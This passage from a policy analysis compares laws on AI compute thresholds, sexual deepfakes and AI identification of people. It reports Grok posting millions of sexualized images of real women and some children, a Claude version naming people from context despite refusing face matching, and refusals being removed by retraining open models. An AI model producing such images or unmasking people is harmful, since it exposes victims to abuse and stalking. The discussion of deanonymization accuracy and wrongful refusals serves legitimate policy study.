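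The incentives to avoid the rules also differ. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars a quarter if it had no chip to sell in China. A developer that exceeds the EU's compute threshold has to pay for tests and paperwork, a modest burden for a company that already spends hundreds of millions on a model. A small company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations might well stop at 0.9 × 10^25, but it would lose little capability.

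An anti-avoidance clause can deal with a company that splits one training run into two on paper, but it doesn't help when better algorithms reduce the computation that honest and evasive developers alike need. Legislators then have to move the compute threshold or add another test.

### A cheap first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, not for deciding what developers must do about the risks. This filter exempts most of the industry. On H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 per hour, and 10^26 operations cost ten times as much. Few universities or small companies spend that much on one model, so most know without legal advice that they are exempt.

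The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models as algorithms improve, and covers more of the harmless ones as chips become cheaper.

A compute threshold that misses a model is a much less serious problem when officials can still add that model individually. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's law has no comparable way to add a single model.

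The laws also differ in how quickly officials can revise the threshold. The US export bureau can do so almost immediately, and it made the January 2026 change without consulting the public first. Even so, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 for about a year before the bureau restricted them. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act to reflect better algorithms or hardware.

California's process is slower. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, by January 2027 it will be about a quarter of what it was when the governor signed the law in September 2025.

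## Sexual deepfakes: bans based on the output

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images of real people naked or in sexual acts. Lawmakers can describe these images more easily than officials can describe a dangerous AI model, which is why officials limit chips and training compute instead. The person in the image suffers much the same harm whichever program made it. The United States bans publishing these images, however they were made. Britain and the EU have also banned some of the tools, so they have to decide how to treat general image editors that can also make such images.

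### The American definition

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. An image is a digital forgery if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is an "intimate visual depiction", a term from an earlier federal law that mainly covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct.
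- It shows all or part of a real person, together with the person's face, likeness or another recognizable feature, such as a birthmark.
- Someone made it using "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means", which includes altering a real photograph.
- A reasonable person looking at the whole image could not distinguish it from an authentic one.

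The condition about technology excludes almost no methods. Someone who switches from one image generator to another, or to ordinary editing software, still produces a digital forgery. In the simple model of switching, the ban lowers every method's score by the same expected penalty, so it may persuade a user to give up but gives nobody a legal reason to prefer one program to another.

The condition about realism leaves more room for workarounds. If a publisher stamps "AI-generated" across a fake, a defence lawyer could argue that a reasonable person would no longer mistake it for a real photograph. The label does little to protect the woman depicted when her colleagues see the image. *S 1837*, a bill that has passed the US Senate, uses a similar definition but applies it regardless of labels or context.

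In a case about an adult, prosecutors must also prove that what the image shows was not voluntarily exposed by the person in a public or commercial setting and is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher caused harm or meant to. In a case about a child, they must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for those of children. Consent to make an image does not count as consent to publish it. Exceptions cover police work, court proceedings and medical uses, among others.

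The offence still depends on one technical element, publication through an "interactive computer service", which includes most websites and apps. The Act does not cover a student who prints a fake of a teacher and pins it to a noticeboard, though state law may apply. It also does not cover someone who makes a fake of an adult and shows it to nobody.

Britain has also criminalised the earlier steps. Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Both offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person, so the method used to make it again makes no difference. A request is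 an offence even if nobody makes the image, and wherever the maker is. Someone in England therefore still commits an offence by sending the request to a foreign website, whereas Chinese companies could use restricted chips by renting them abroad.

### Bans on the tools

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, altering, providing or offering a "thing" that is "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" includes a program, a service or information in electronic form, and the text does not mention AI. The offence took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison.

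Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. They do not have to prove what the defendant intended. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to create such images without consent. Requiring defendants to prove this raises a civil-liberties concern. The government replied in a human rights memorandum on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026) that the maker knows what precautions it took, and that prosecutors must first prove the rest of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

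The EU added its ban late in the legislative process. The European Commission had not proposed one in November 2025, and the member states and the European Parliament each added a version the following spring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted the final text into Article 5 of the AI Act, which also restricts live face recognition. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

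The ban concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market in either of these cases:

- The company intends the system to produce such material.
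- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Someone breaks the rule only by using an AI system to make such material, so an accidental result does not count. The AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate at home is probably a matter for national criminal law.

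Legislators exempted cartoons, images of people nobody can identify, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and edits that expose nothing new, such as brightening a picture. Apps for trying on clothes may continue to operate if they expose no intimate parts or the person shown consents. Doctors may make medical images on similar terms, and in an emergency they may make them of a patient who cannot consent.

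### A general image editor under each law

Suppose a company sells an editor that people mostly use to remove lamp posts from holiday photographs, but that could also produce a nude fake. A British jury would first consider whether a reasonable person would think the company supplied it for making intimate images. The jury would probably decide not, and the company would then have committed no offence, even if its safeguards were weak. The jury might decide otherwise if the company advertised that use, or kept the feature unchanged after learning that a large share of customers wanted it for making such images. The company would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps.

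The EU ban would probably apply to the same editor once ordinary users could repeatedly get such images from it. The company would then need safeguards in line with the state of the art, though they need not be perfect, and would have to correct any misuse it observed or learned of. The EU rule thus requires more of companies that make ordinary editors, while the British rule is harsher on the companies it covers.

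| | American Act | British tool offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Publishing an image | Making or supplying a tool | Selling a tool, or using it for this purpose |
| Start | May 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Technology | Any technological means | Any program, service or other "thing" | AI systems only |
| General image editor | Lawful to supply | Lawful unless a reasonable person would think it is for this use | Needs safeguards if such images are foreseeable and reproducible |

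If Britain drives specialized "nudify" apps off the market, some of their customers will try general image editors, whose makers may have no duty under the tool offence to stop them. Those customers would still be breaking the law on creating images, but the police would have to find them one at a time. Under the EU's second case, regulators can instead require the editor's maker to add safeguards for all users.

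### Grok and the edge of the definition

The best-documented case of a general tool producing sexualized images at scale began in late December 2025. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

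The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, that total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

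Neither estimate measures how many images were illegal. The campaign group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* says the group's total may be too high, because the group did not examine users' requests and could not tell whether a photograph was already sexual before Grok edited it. If a swimwear model had Grok change the background of her own picture, that picture could be in the total.

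The bikini images fall near the edge of each legal definition. According to The Story Exchange's *Women and Children Are Being Digitally Undressed on Social Media*, the American definition includes uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or women's nipples, all of which a bikini usually hides. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, still thought many of the skimpier images could be illegal. One possible ground is that the definition also covers some sexual content without nudity. The British definition is wider and includes breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear or something of similar size.

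| Fake photograph of an adult who did not consent | American definition | EU definition | British definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| In a bikini, in an ordinary pose | Usually not covered | Not covered unless it exposes intimate parts, such as the buttocks | Probably covered if the bikini hides no more than underwear would |
| In a leotard, in an ordinary pose | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

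On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok on the network to paying users. A week later it announced that nobody could ask Grok's X account for images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private. In *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, the campaign group NCOSE reported that in its tests on 16 January, users in the United States could still put people in bikinis, both in the standalone app and within X.

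People who use the app instead of the public account make the same images in a different place. The leotards look more like a shift towards permitted output, but the evidence is thin, because the reporters did not say how many such images there were or whether the people requesting them had first wanted bikinis. The limit was also X's own policy, not a law. Nvidia's H20 is much clearer evidence that people respond to a limit by making something that falls just below it.

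The value of the substitute depends on what the user wanted. A fake image of a colleague in a leotard won't satisfy someone who wants a nude picture, but it may work almost as well as a nude for humiliating her in front of her followers. Even so, most people would probably rather be shown in a leotard than nude, so the shift is partly a success.

Lawmakers could extend the bans to clothed images. In *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime* (Feldman, 2026), the legal scholar Noah Feldman proposed extending the Take It Down Act to any misappropriation of a person's likeness, which he thought Congress could do without violating the First Amendment. This would remove the incentive to stay just short of nudity. But it could also cover a satirist's fake photograph of a senator asleep at a desk, unless Congress wrote exceptions for satire and news. The British definition is narrower but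 would still cover some clothed images, because it includes anything a reasonable person would consider a sexual act. It could cover an image of someone in a leotard in a sexual pose, though there would be more argument over what counts as sexual.

### How regulators responded

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*). California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

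In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed the company's new restrictions but kept the case open. According to a Digital Policy Alert timeline, Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction and announced an audit of X and Grok using test accounts. Ofcom was acting under the Online Safety Act, which did not cover every chatbot. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act did not apply to a chatbot if users could interact only with the bot, it did not search multiple websites or databases, and it could not generate pornography.

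On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed a separate weakness in how it kept children from seeing pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator had still not issued a provisional finding nine months after the investigation began. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

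MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported in April that the UK's new crime law would require companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and prevent people from uploading them again. It also reported that AI chatbots would come under the rules on illegal content. In September, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against such images in place.

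### Removal on request

The American Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It also sent warning letters to 12 nudify websites, which face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply*, 2026).

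In a template for these letters, FTC staff treated the sites as "covered platforms", which include any service that regularly publishes or makes available intimate images without consent. This lets the agency pursue a tool's operator under a law about output. The law is a weak control on tools, though, because the victim has to identify the image and help the platform find it. If a site shows a fake only to the customer who ordered it, the woman in it does not know it exists and so cannot report it.

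Removal also comes after the harm has started. At its January rate, Grok would have posted almost a million more images in the 48 hours that a platform has to answer one removal request. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that anyone with the direct address could still open images from deleted posts. The American removal duty was not yet in force. Even now, it requires platforms only to make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", so a victim may have to report a cropped version separately.

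A moderator has to decide on each request with little evidence. The complainant supplies a signature, contact details and a brief statement of their good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. The moderator cannot tell from the picture whether the woman in it agreed to its publication, or whether she is the complainant or a lookalike.

Platforms have a financial incentive to remove posts. Suppose a post is worth $10 to a platform, and refusing a valid removal request would cost it $53,088. Removing the post is then cheaper whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about 0.02%. If the agency penalized only one wrongful refusal in a thousand, that figure would rise to about 19%, and the platform would still do better to grant many doubtful requests. The Act also protects platforms from legal claims over good-faith removals. It has no size threshold, so small platforms have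 the same deadline as X (Willkie, *Congress Passes Take It Down Act*, 2025).

Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the removal duty was broader than the criminal offence and had too few safeguards against requests made in bad faith. The text supports this, since the offence exempts matters of public concern and the removal duty does not. A prison guard could demand the removal of a news photograph that shows him naked and abusing an inmate, even though publishing it may be lawful.

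Supporters can reply that a fake nude may reach everyone the victim knows before a court hears the case, and that wrongly removing a lawful picture usually does less damage than leaving up an unlawful one. This argument is persuasive for pictures of most private individuals, but much less so for journalism. EU legislators answered similar concerns about free expression by pointing to the limits of their ban. It covers only realistic images of identifiable people who did not consent, and it requires only reasonable safeguards from makers of general tools.

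Victims have few options if a platform refuses to remove an image. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, notes that the Act does not expressly let victims sue, and that it is unclear whether a 2022 law allowing lawsuits over real intimate images also covers fakes. The Act also gives people no right to contest the removal of their lawful posts. American copyright law, which has a similar removal process, lets the poster object and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. Congress could add both protections without changing the definition of a digital forgery.

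## Identifying people with general-purpose AI models

Developers of chatbots that can read, look at photographs and search the web have a harder problem than the makers of image editors, who have to prevent one kind of picture. With chatbots, the output people worry about is often just a name, and a model can arrive at a name in many ways. Given a photograph of a woman speaking at a conference, a general-purpose model might recognize her face, read her name badge or the caption, or read the banner behind her and find her in the event's programme online. If she writes under a pseudonym, her job, her town and her turns of phrase may be enough to identify her.

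A police department that lost face search had to buy another product, such as Flock's FreeForm, to search by clothing. A general-purpose model offers all these routes to identifying someone in one product. In the simple model of switching, the burden c is nearly the same for each route, so a rule against one deters few users if another gives the same name. The user may not know which route the AI model took.

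### How developers have treated faces

OpenAI faced this problem in 2023 while preparing to release GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could analyze images. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, an OpenAI researcher told the New York Times that the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but, unlike Clearview AI's software, did not match faces to pictures from the internet.

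OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model declined more than 98% of such requests. The test photographs showed celebrities, politicians and OpenAI's own employees, who stood in for private individuals. The model was also supposed to refuse to say whether two pictures showed the same person.

These refusals were hard on blind users. By September 2023, about 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing the model through the Be My Eyes app, requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people they met looked like. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. The company left open whether models should name public figures such as Alan Turing and whether blind users should get special treatment.

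A year later, OpenAI set a more precise rule for voices in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a model that could listen to speech. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a database of company policies, quotes the rule. The model should refuse to identify a celebrity who says a random sentence, but if anyone recites "four score and seven years ago", it should answer Abraham Lincoln. This rule is based on technique, since it bars the model from matching a voice but lets it use the words. The example is easy, though, because Lincoln wrote the words and is plainly not the speaker. A recording in which a private person mentions her employer and her street would better test whether OpenAI accepted identification from context.

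Anthropic's early rule for its model Claude restricted both recognizing faces and naming people. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quoted the rule from Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Anthropic instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind". People who really are face blind often recognize their friends by hair, clothes or voice, so this phrase alone would still let Claude identify people by such features. But Anthropic also instructed Claude never to name anyone in an image that contained a face. If the user said who the person was, Claude could discuss that person without confirming that the image showed them.

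### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, resemble the EU's AI Act. They bar users from building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and from using biometrics to identify people remotely in real time in public places. They also bar collecting or profiling people's private information without authorization, whatever the method. They contain no general ban on naming a person in a photograph.

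The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, states that a model should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. This rule applies to what the model outputs, regardless of how it finds the information. For example, a model may tell a user the office telephone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number.

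Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mostly defines its ban on surveillance by function rather than technique. Users may not track people without their consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, online activities or associations, and the policy gives face recognition as one example. Following someone across cameras by their coat and backpack would also break the ban. The ban covers both recorded and live data, so it doesn't have the AI Act's gap between live and recorded video.

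Anthropic's policy bans users from identifying the person behind anonymous activity if the purpose is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It exempts tracking that people have agreed to, authorized security research and journalism, unless someone uses these for a banned purpose.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images", with no exception for captions, badges or heads of state. But the published system prompt for one of the company's current models, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), no longer mentions faces. It instructs the model to decline only when helping would create a specific risk of serious harm. Anthropic may still apply the rule, since it can train a model to refuse without an instruction in the prompt.

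Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars users from using biometrics without "legally-required consent" and from tracking or monitoring people without their consent. The first clause depends on local law, so the same request could be allowed in one country and barred in another.

Amazon's wording is perhaps the broadest. Its Nova models do not identify or name individuals in "images, documents or videos", according to Amazon's *Image understanding limitations*. Read literally, this would stop a model from naming the signer of a scanned letter.

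| Rule | Recognizing a face | Naming someone from context |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Barred for databases without consent and for live use in public | Allowed, unless it compromises privacy, for example by profiling |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Depends on whether the answer is private or sensitive | Same |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Barred for tracking without consent | Barred for tracking without consent, or for unmasking someone in order to harm them |
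| Anthropic, vision guide | Barred if it names someone in an image | Barred if it names someone in an image |
| Google | Barred without legally required consent | Barred if it tracks or monitors without consent |
| Amazon | Barred | Barred in images, documents and videos |

A developer can also change whom a rule covers. Microsoft once barred all customers of its Azure OpenAI Service from identifying people by their faces. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that in 2024 the company replaced this rule with a ban on face recognition by or for American police departments. Police in other countries faced fewer restrictions, but Microsoft barred police everywhere from using the service for live face recognition on mobile devices, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

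Written rules are an imperfect guide to what models do. In July 2025 the blogger minimaxir (2025) gave six models the same photograph of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg and asked for their names from left to right. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5-VL got both names right, Llama 4 Scout put them in the wrong order, and Mistral Small 3.2 mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg. One picture of two celebrities is too small a test to give a useful error rate, but it shows that a user refused by one model can ask another.

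A model can also substitute one method for another by itself. In *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a pilot test with five photographs, a 2026 version of Claude declined to match faces but sometimes named people from context. The user only has to ask who someone is, whereas in the other cases a police officer, a plant breeder or a chemist had to decide to use a different method.

### What models can infer from writing

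The best-known early study of inference from text is *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues. They collected comments from 520 Reddit users and had people label characteristics such as each user's age, sex, location, occupation and income. They then had language models infer the same characteristics from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that using the models cost about a hundredth as much as the human labelling.

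The models had only the comments, while the labellers could also see which forums each person had posted in and use a search engine, which makes the result more impressive. But the labels were themselves inferences that nobody checked against the users' real lives, so the 85% measures agreement with careful readers. If a man had pretended to be a woman for years, both the labellers and the model might have been wrong.

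Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes obvious personal details. The model's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool removed place names but left clues such as a remark about a local traffic habit or a slang word for a sandwich.

A model can infer a person's characteristics without identifying them. Suppose it infers that an anonymous writer is a female dentist aged 41 in a city of a million people. If one resident in 1,000 is a dentist, half of the dentists are women and one in 50 of those women is 41, the description fits 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 = 10 people. If each of the four inferences is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right about 52% of the time (0.85⁴), so the writer is not among those ten people about half the time.

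Web search can close much of this gap, because a model can check its guesses against what candidates have published. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined 24 of the interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released without participants' names. Li used widely available models with web search to look for the research each scientist described, and the models linked six of the interviews to specific publications. This identified the interviewee in some cases and left a short list of co-authors in others. The sample is small, and scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work under their own names.

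*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, is the strongest study so far. So that they could check the model's answers, the researchers chose members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the direct identifiers before giving the text to the model. The model, which had web access, correctly identified 67% of 338 users. About one in ten of the names it gave was wrong, and it gave no name for the remaining users.

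The researchers also tested matching between two fixed collections of profiles, such as forum accounts and professional profiles, which let them compare language models with older methods. In the best case, the language models found 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, meaning nine in ten proposed matches were right. For 1,000 people with a true match, that would be about 680 correct matches and 76 wrong ones. The best older method found almost none of the true matches at the same precision.

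These figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Someone who has once linked a forum account to a real name has probably been less careful in other posts too. But the tests used models from 2025 or early 2026, and later ones search and reason better.

A wrong match can do as much damage as a right one. If employers use a model with a 10% error rate to find out who posted complaints, one in ten accused employees will be innocent, and a confident explanation from the model may make the mistake harder to contest.

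### Locating photographs

A photograph's location can expose someone even if no one is in the picture. In 2023, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-4V that the model could generally identify only the city where a photograph was taken, which reduced the chance of finding a person's exact location with the model alone.

Models improved quickly. In an early version of *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, 50 real photographs of the kind people share. It placed 60% of them within a mile of where they were taken. The researchers later expanded the set to 500 photographs and found that several models did better than people with no special training.

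How well models can locate a photo depends heavily on the kind of picture. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on ordinary street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. One possible reason is that people tend to photograph distinctive places. This is bad for privacy because models are best at locating the kind of pictures people post.

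In *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025), the investigative group Bellingcat compared 20 models with Google Lens, an existing image search tool, by testing them on 25 of its own travel photographs and scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Only three models, all from OpenAI, beat Google Lens, and not by much. In mid-2025, a person whom a chatbot refused could therefore have got a fairly similar answer from a free search tool. The models' advantage over older tools was much smaller here than the one Lermen and colleagues found for linking accounts, where the older methods barely worked.

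These studies measure what models can do. None of them shows that people who wanted face recognition turned to analyzing writing style or photo location because a developer had refused their requests. Most people who ask where a picture was taken have probably never wanted to match a face.

### Six requests under three wordings

Suppose a developer wants to stop its model from exposing people who do not want to be found. It could write the rule in any of these ways:

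- **Technique-based:** the model must not recognize a person by comparing faces.
- **Function-based:** the model must not work out who a person is, or where they are or have been.
- **Output-based:** the model must not give the name of a person whom the user has not already named.

The table shows how these rules apply to six kinds of request, each with a harmful and a harmless version. "Refuse" means the rule covers the request.

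| Request | Harmful version | Harmless version | Technique | Function | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a face | Naming a stranger seen on a train | Naming a head of state in a press photograph | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Matching a gait | Naming a masked demonstrator | Finding which consenting patient a clinic's unlabelled video shows | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Following a coat and backpack | Tracing a former partner through several shops | Finding a lost child in a shopping centre | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
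| Reading a name badge | Naming a nurse whom the user wants to threaten | Telling a blind guest who is greeting them | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Locating a photograph | Finding someone who has fled an abusive husband | Finding the beach in a picture of the user's late grandfather | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Attributing an anonymous post | Exposing a whistleblower | Working out who wrote an 18th-century pamphlet | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
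| **Misses** | | | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| **Wrongful refusals** | | | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The technique-based rule covers only the case of the stranger on the train. The function-based rule covers every case, but it also blocks requests from the blind guest and the parent of the lost child. The output-based rule covers more cases than the technique-based rule but misses answers such as a list of sightings or the name of a beach, because they don't contain a person's name.

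Each rule leads to six mistakes in total, which is unavoidable because it treats the two versions of a request alike. A model following the rule either refuses both and wrongs the harmless user, or answers both and helps the harmful one. Changing the method, function or output in the definition only changes which mistake the model makes. To reduce the number of mistakes, a rule needs to use something that differs between the two versions.

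A narrower output-based rule does this to some extent. Suppose the model may not give the name of a living private individual, or the place where such a person lives or is staying. It would name the head of state, find the grandfather's beach and attribute the pamphlet. It would still refuse in the clinic and blind guest cases and miss the former partner in the shops, so it would make three mistakes instead of six. OpenAI's distinction between a mayor's office number and her mobile number works the same way.

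All the wordings allow a model to describe a photograph for a blind user without naming anyone. But if the user asks which person in a family picture is his sister, the model has to compare faces or use other clues to her identity. The technique-based rule allows it to pick her out by the red dress he remembers, but not by comparing faces with the photograph of her on his phone.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

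A count of mistakes gives each one the same weight, even though a mistake involving a whistleblower is more serious than one involving a holidaymaker. It also leaves out how often people make each request and whether a refusal stops the harmful user.

Let f be the share of requests of one kind that are harmful, M the harm from answering one of those, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Let r be the residual function, here the share of the harm that the user could still do by another route. Refusing prevents M(1 − r) of harm in each harmful case, so it is worthwhile when

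f × M × (1 − r) > (1 − f) × R.

Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and answering it does 1,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. If the user could do half the harm without the model, answering adds an expected harm of 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, while refusing has an expected harm of 0.99, so the model should refuse. If the user could do 95% of the harm without the model, answering adds only 0.5, so the model should answer.

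This favours letting the model read a name badge. Most people who have a clear photograph of the badge can read it themselves, so r is close to one, and a refusal mainly affects people who cannot see it. It also favours having the model refuse to unmask an anonymous poster, because Lermen and colleagues judged that a skilled investigator would need hours to match the model's work. Few people would spend hours identifying a stranger who annoyed them online, though a company looking for a whistleblower might.

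Face matching is harder to judge. Specialized face search services already exist, and other general-purpose models may answer when one refuses, which raises r. But r depends partly on what other developers do. If each developer decides to answer because users could go elsewhere, all of them may end up answering. A legal rule covering every developer can lower r in a way that no single company's policy can, at least for models run on the companies' own servers.

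### Purpose and consent

The two cases in each of the table's six pairs differ in purpose, but a model usually receives only the request, and a stalker and a fan can both ask "Who is this?" Sometimes a user reveals a bad purpose, such as wanting to find a wife who has left him. A rule that relies on such disclosures catches people who are careless or who do not think they are doing anything wrong.

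Users can also lie about their purpose. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to tailor political arguments to users who ask to have their own views changed, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI accepts this risk in other cases. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but may describe common methods to someone who claims to run a shop, even though a thief could say the same. OpenAI treats such lies as misuse by the user, which it handles under its usage policies.

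That reasoning applies better to shoplifting than to identification. The answer about shoplifting is general information, and a thief still has to go to a shop and risk being caught. Someone who learns where a former partner lives already has the information he needed, and closing his account later does not make her address secret again.

Consent is just as hard to check. If a user claims that a friend in the picture agreed, the model cannot confirm this with the friend, who is not part of the conversation. If the user claims to be the person in the picture, the developer could verify this by comparing the picture with the user's face, but a ban on face recognition would forbid that comparison.

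An exception for public figures has a similar problem. To determine whether a photograph shows a head of state or a private citizen, the model must first identify the person, or at least compare the face with those of famous people. The exception can therefore limit which identities the model reveals, but it cannot prevent the facial recognition needed to apply it. A developer concerned only about revealing identities could accept this, but one that objects to biometric processing itself could not.

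Consent is easier to establish when a developer builds it into a product. A clinic's patients could agree to gait analysis and enrol their own videos, and the software could compare new videos only with those. Anthropic's exemption for apps in which people have opted in fits this case, but it does not cover identifying strangers, who have not enrolled.

Developers can also look for patterns across a user's requests. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to find activity that suggests misuse. Forty questions in a month about photographs of the same woman are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single question about a beach. However, employees may read innocent users' private conversations in order to protect other people's privacy, and a pattern may become visible only after the model has given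 the harmful answer.

AI companies could also verify users in advance. OpenAI requires users to get its approval before using its services for law enforcement, and Anthropic runs verification programmes that adjust its safeguards for people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar programme could let a missing persons charity use functions that are blocked for other users. It would suit organizations better than the blind guest at a conference, who would have to prove a disability to a technology company to learn who was greeting them.

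All these checks require the developer to run the model. Qwen 2.5-VL, which named both people in the 2025 test, is available to download. Someone who runs it on their own computer has no account for the developer to review or close, and can retrain the model to remove refusals. A developer's rule affects those users mainly through the model's training, and a legislator would have to regulate how they use the model's answers to reach them.

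## Defining dangerous capabilities in general-purpose AI models

If a model names an innocent person as the author of an anonymous post, the developer can correct the model and the person may be able to sue. Such remedies do little good if a model helps someone make a weapon that kills thousands of people. AI companies and some legislators therefore try to define in advance which capabilities a general-purpose model should not have or should not provide to the public. Much of this work concerns chemical and biological weapons.

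A model that could explain a dangerous procedure but refuses still has the capability, and someone who gets past the refusal can use it. A developer can therefore try to remove the knowledge, or leave it in place and block the answers.

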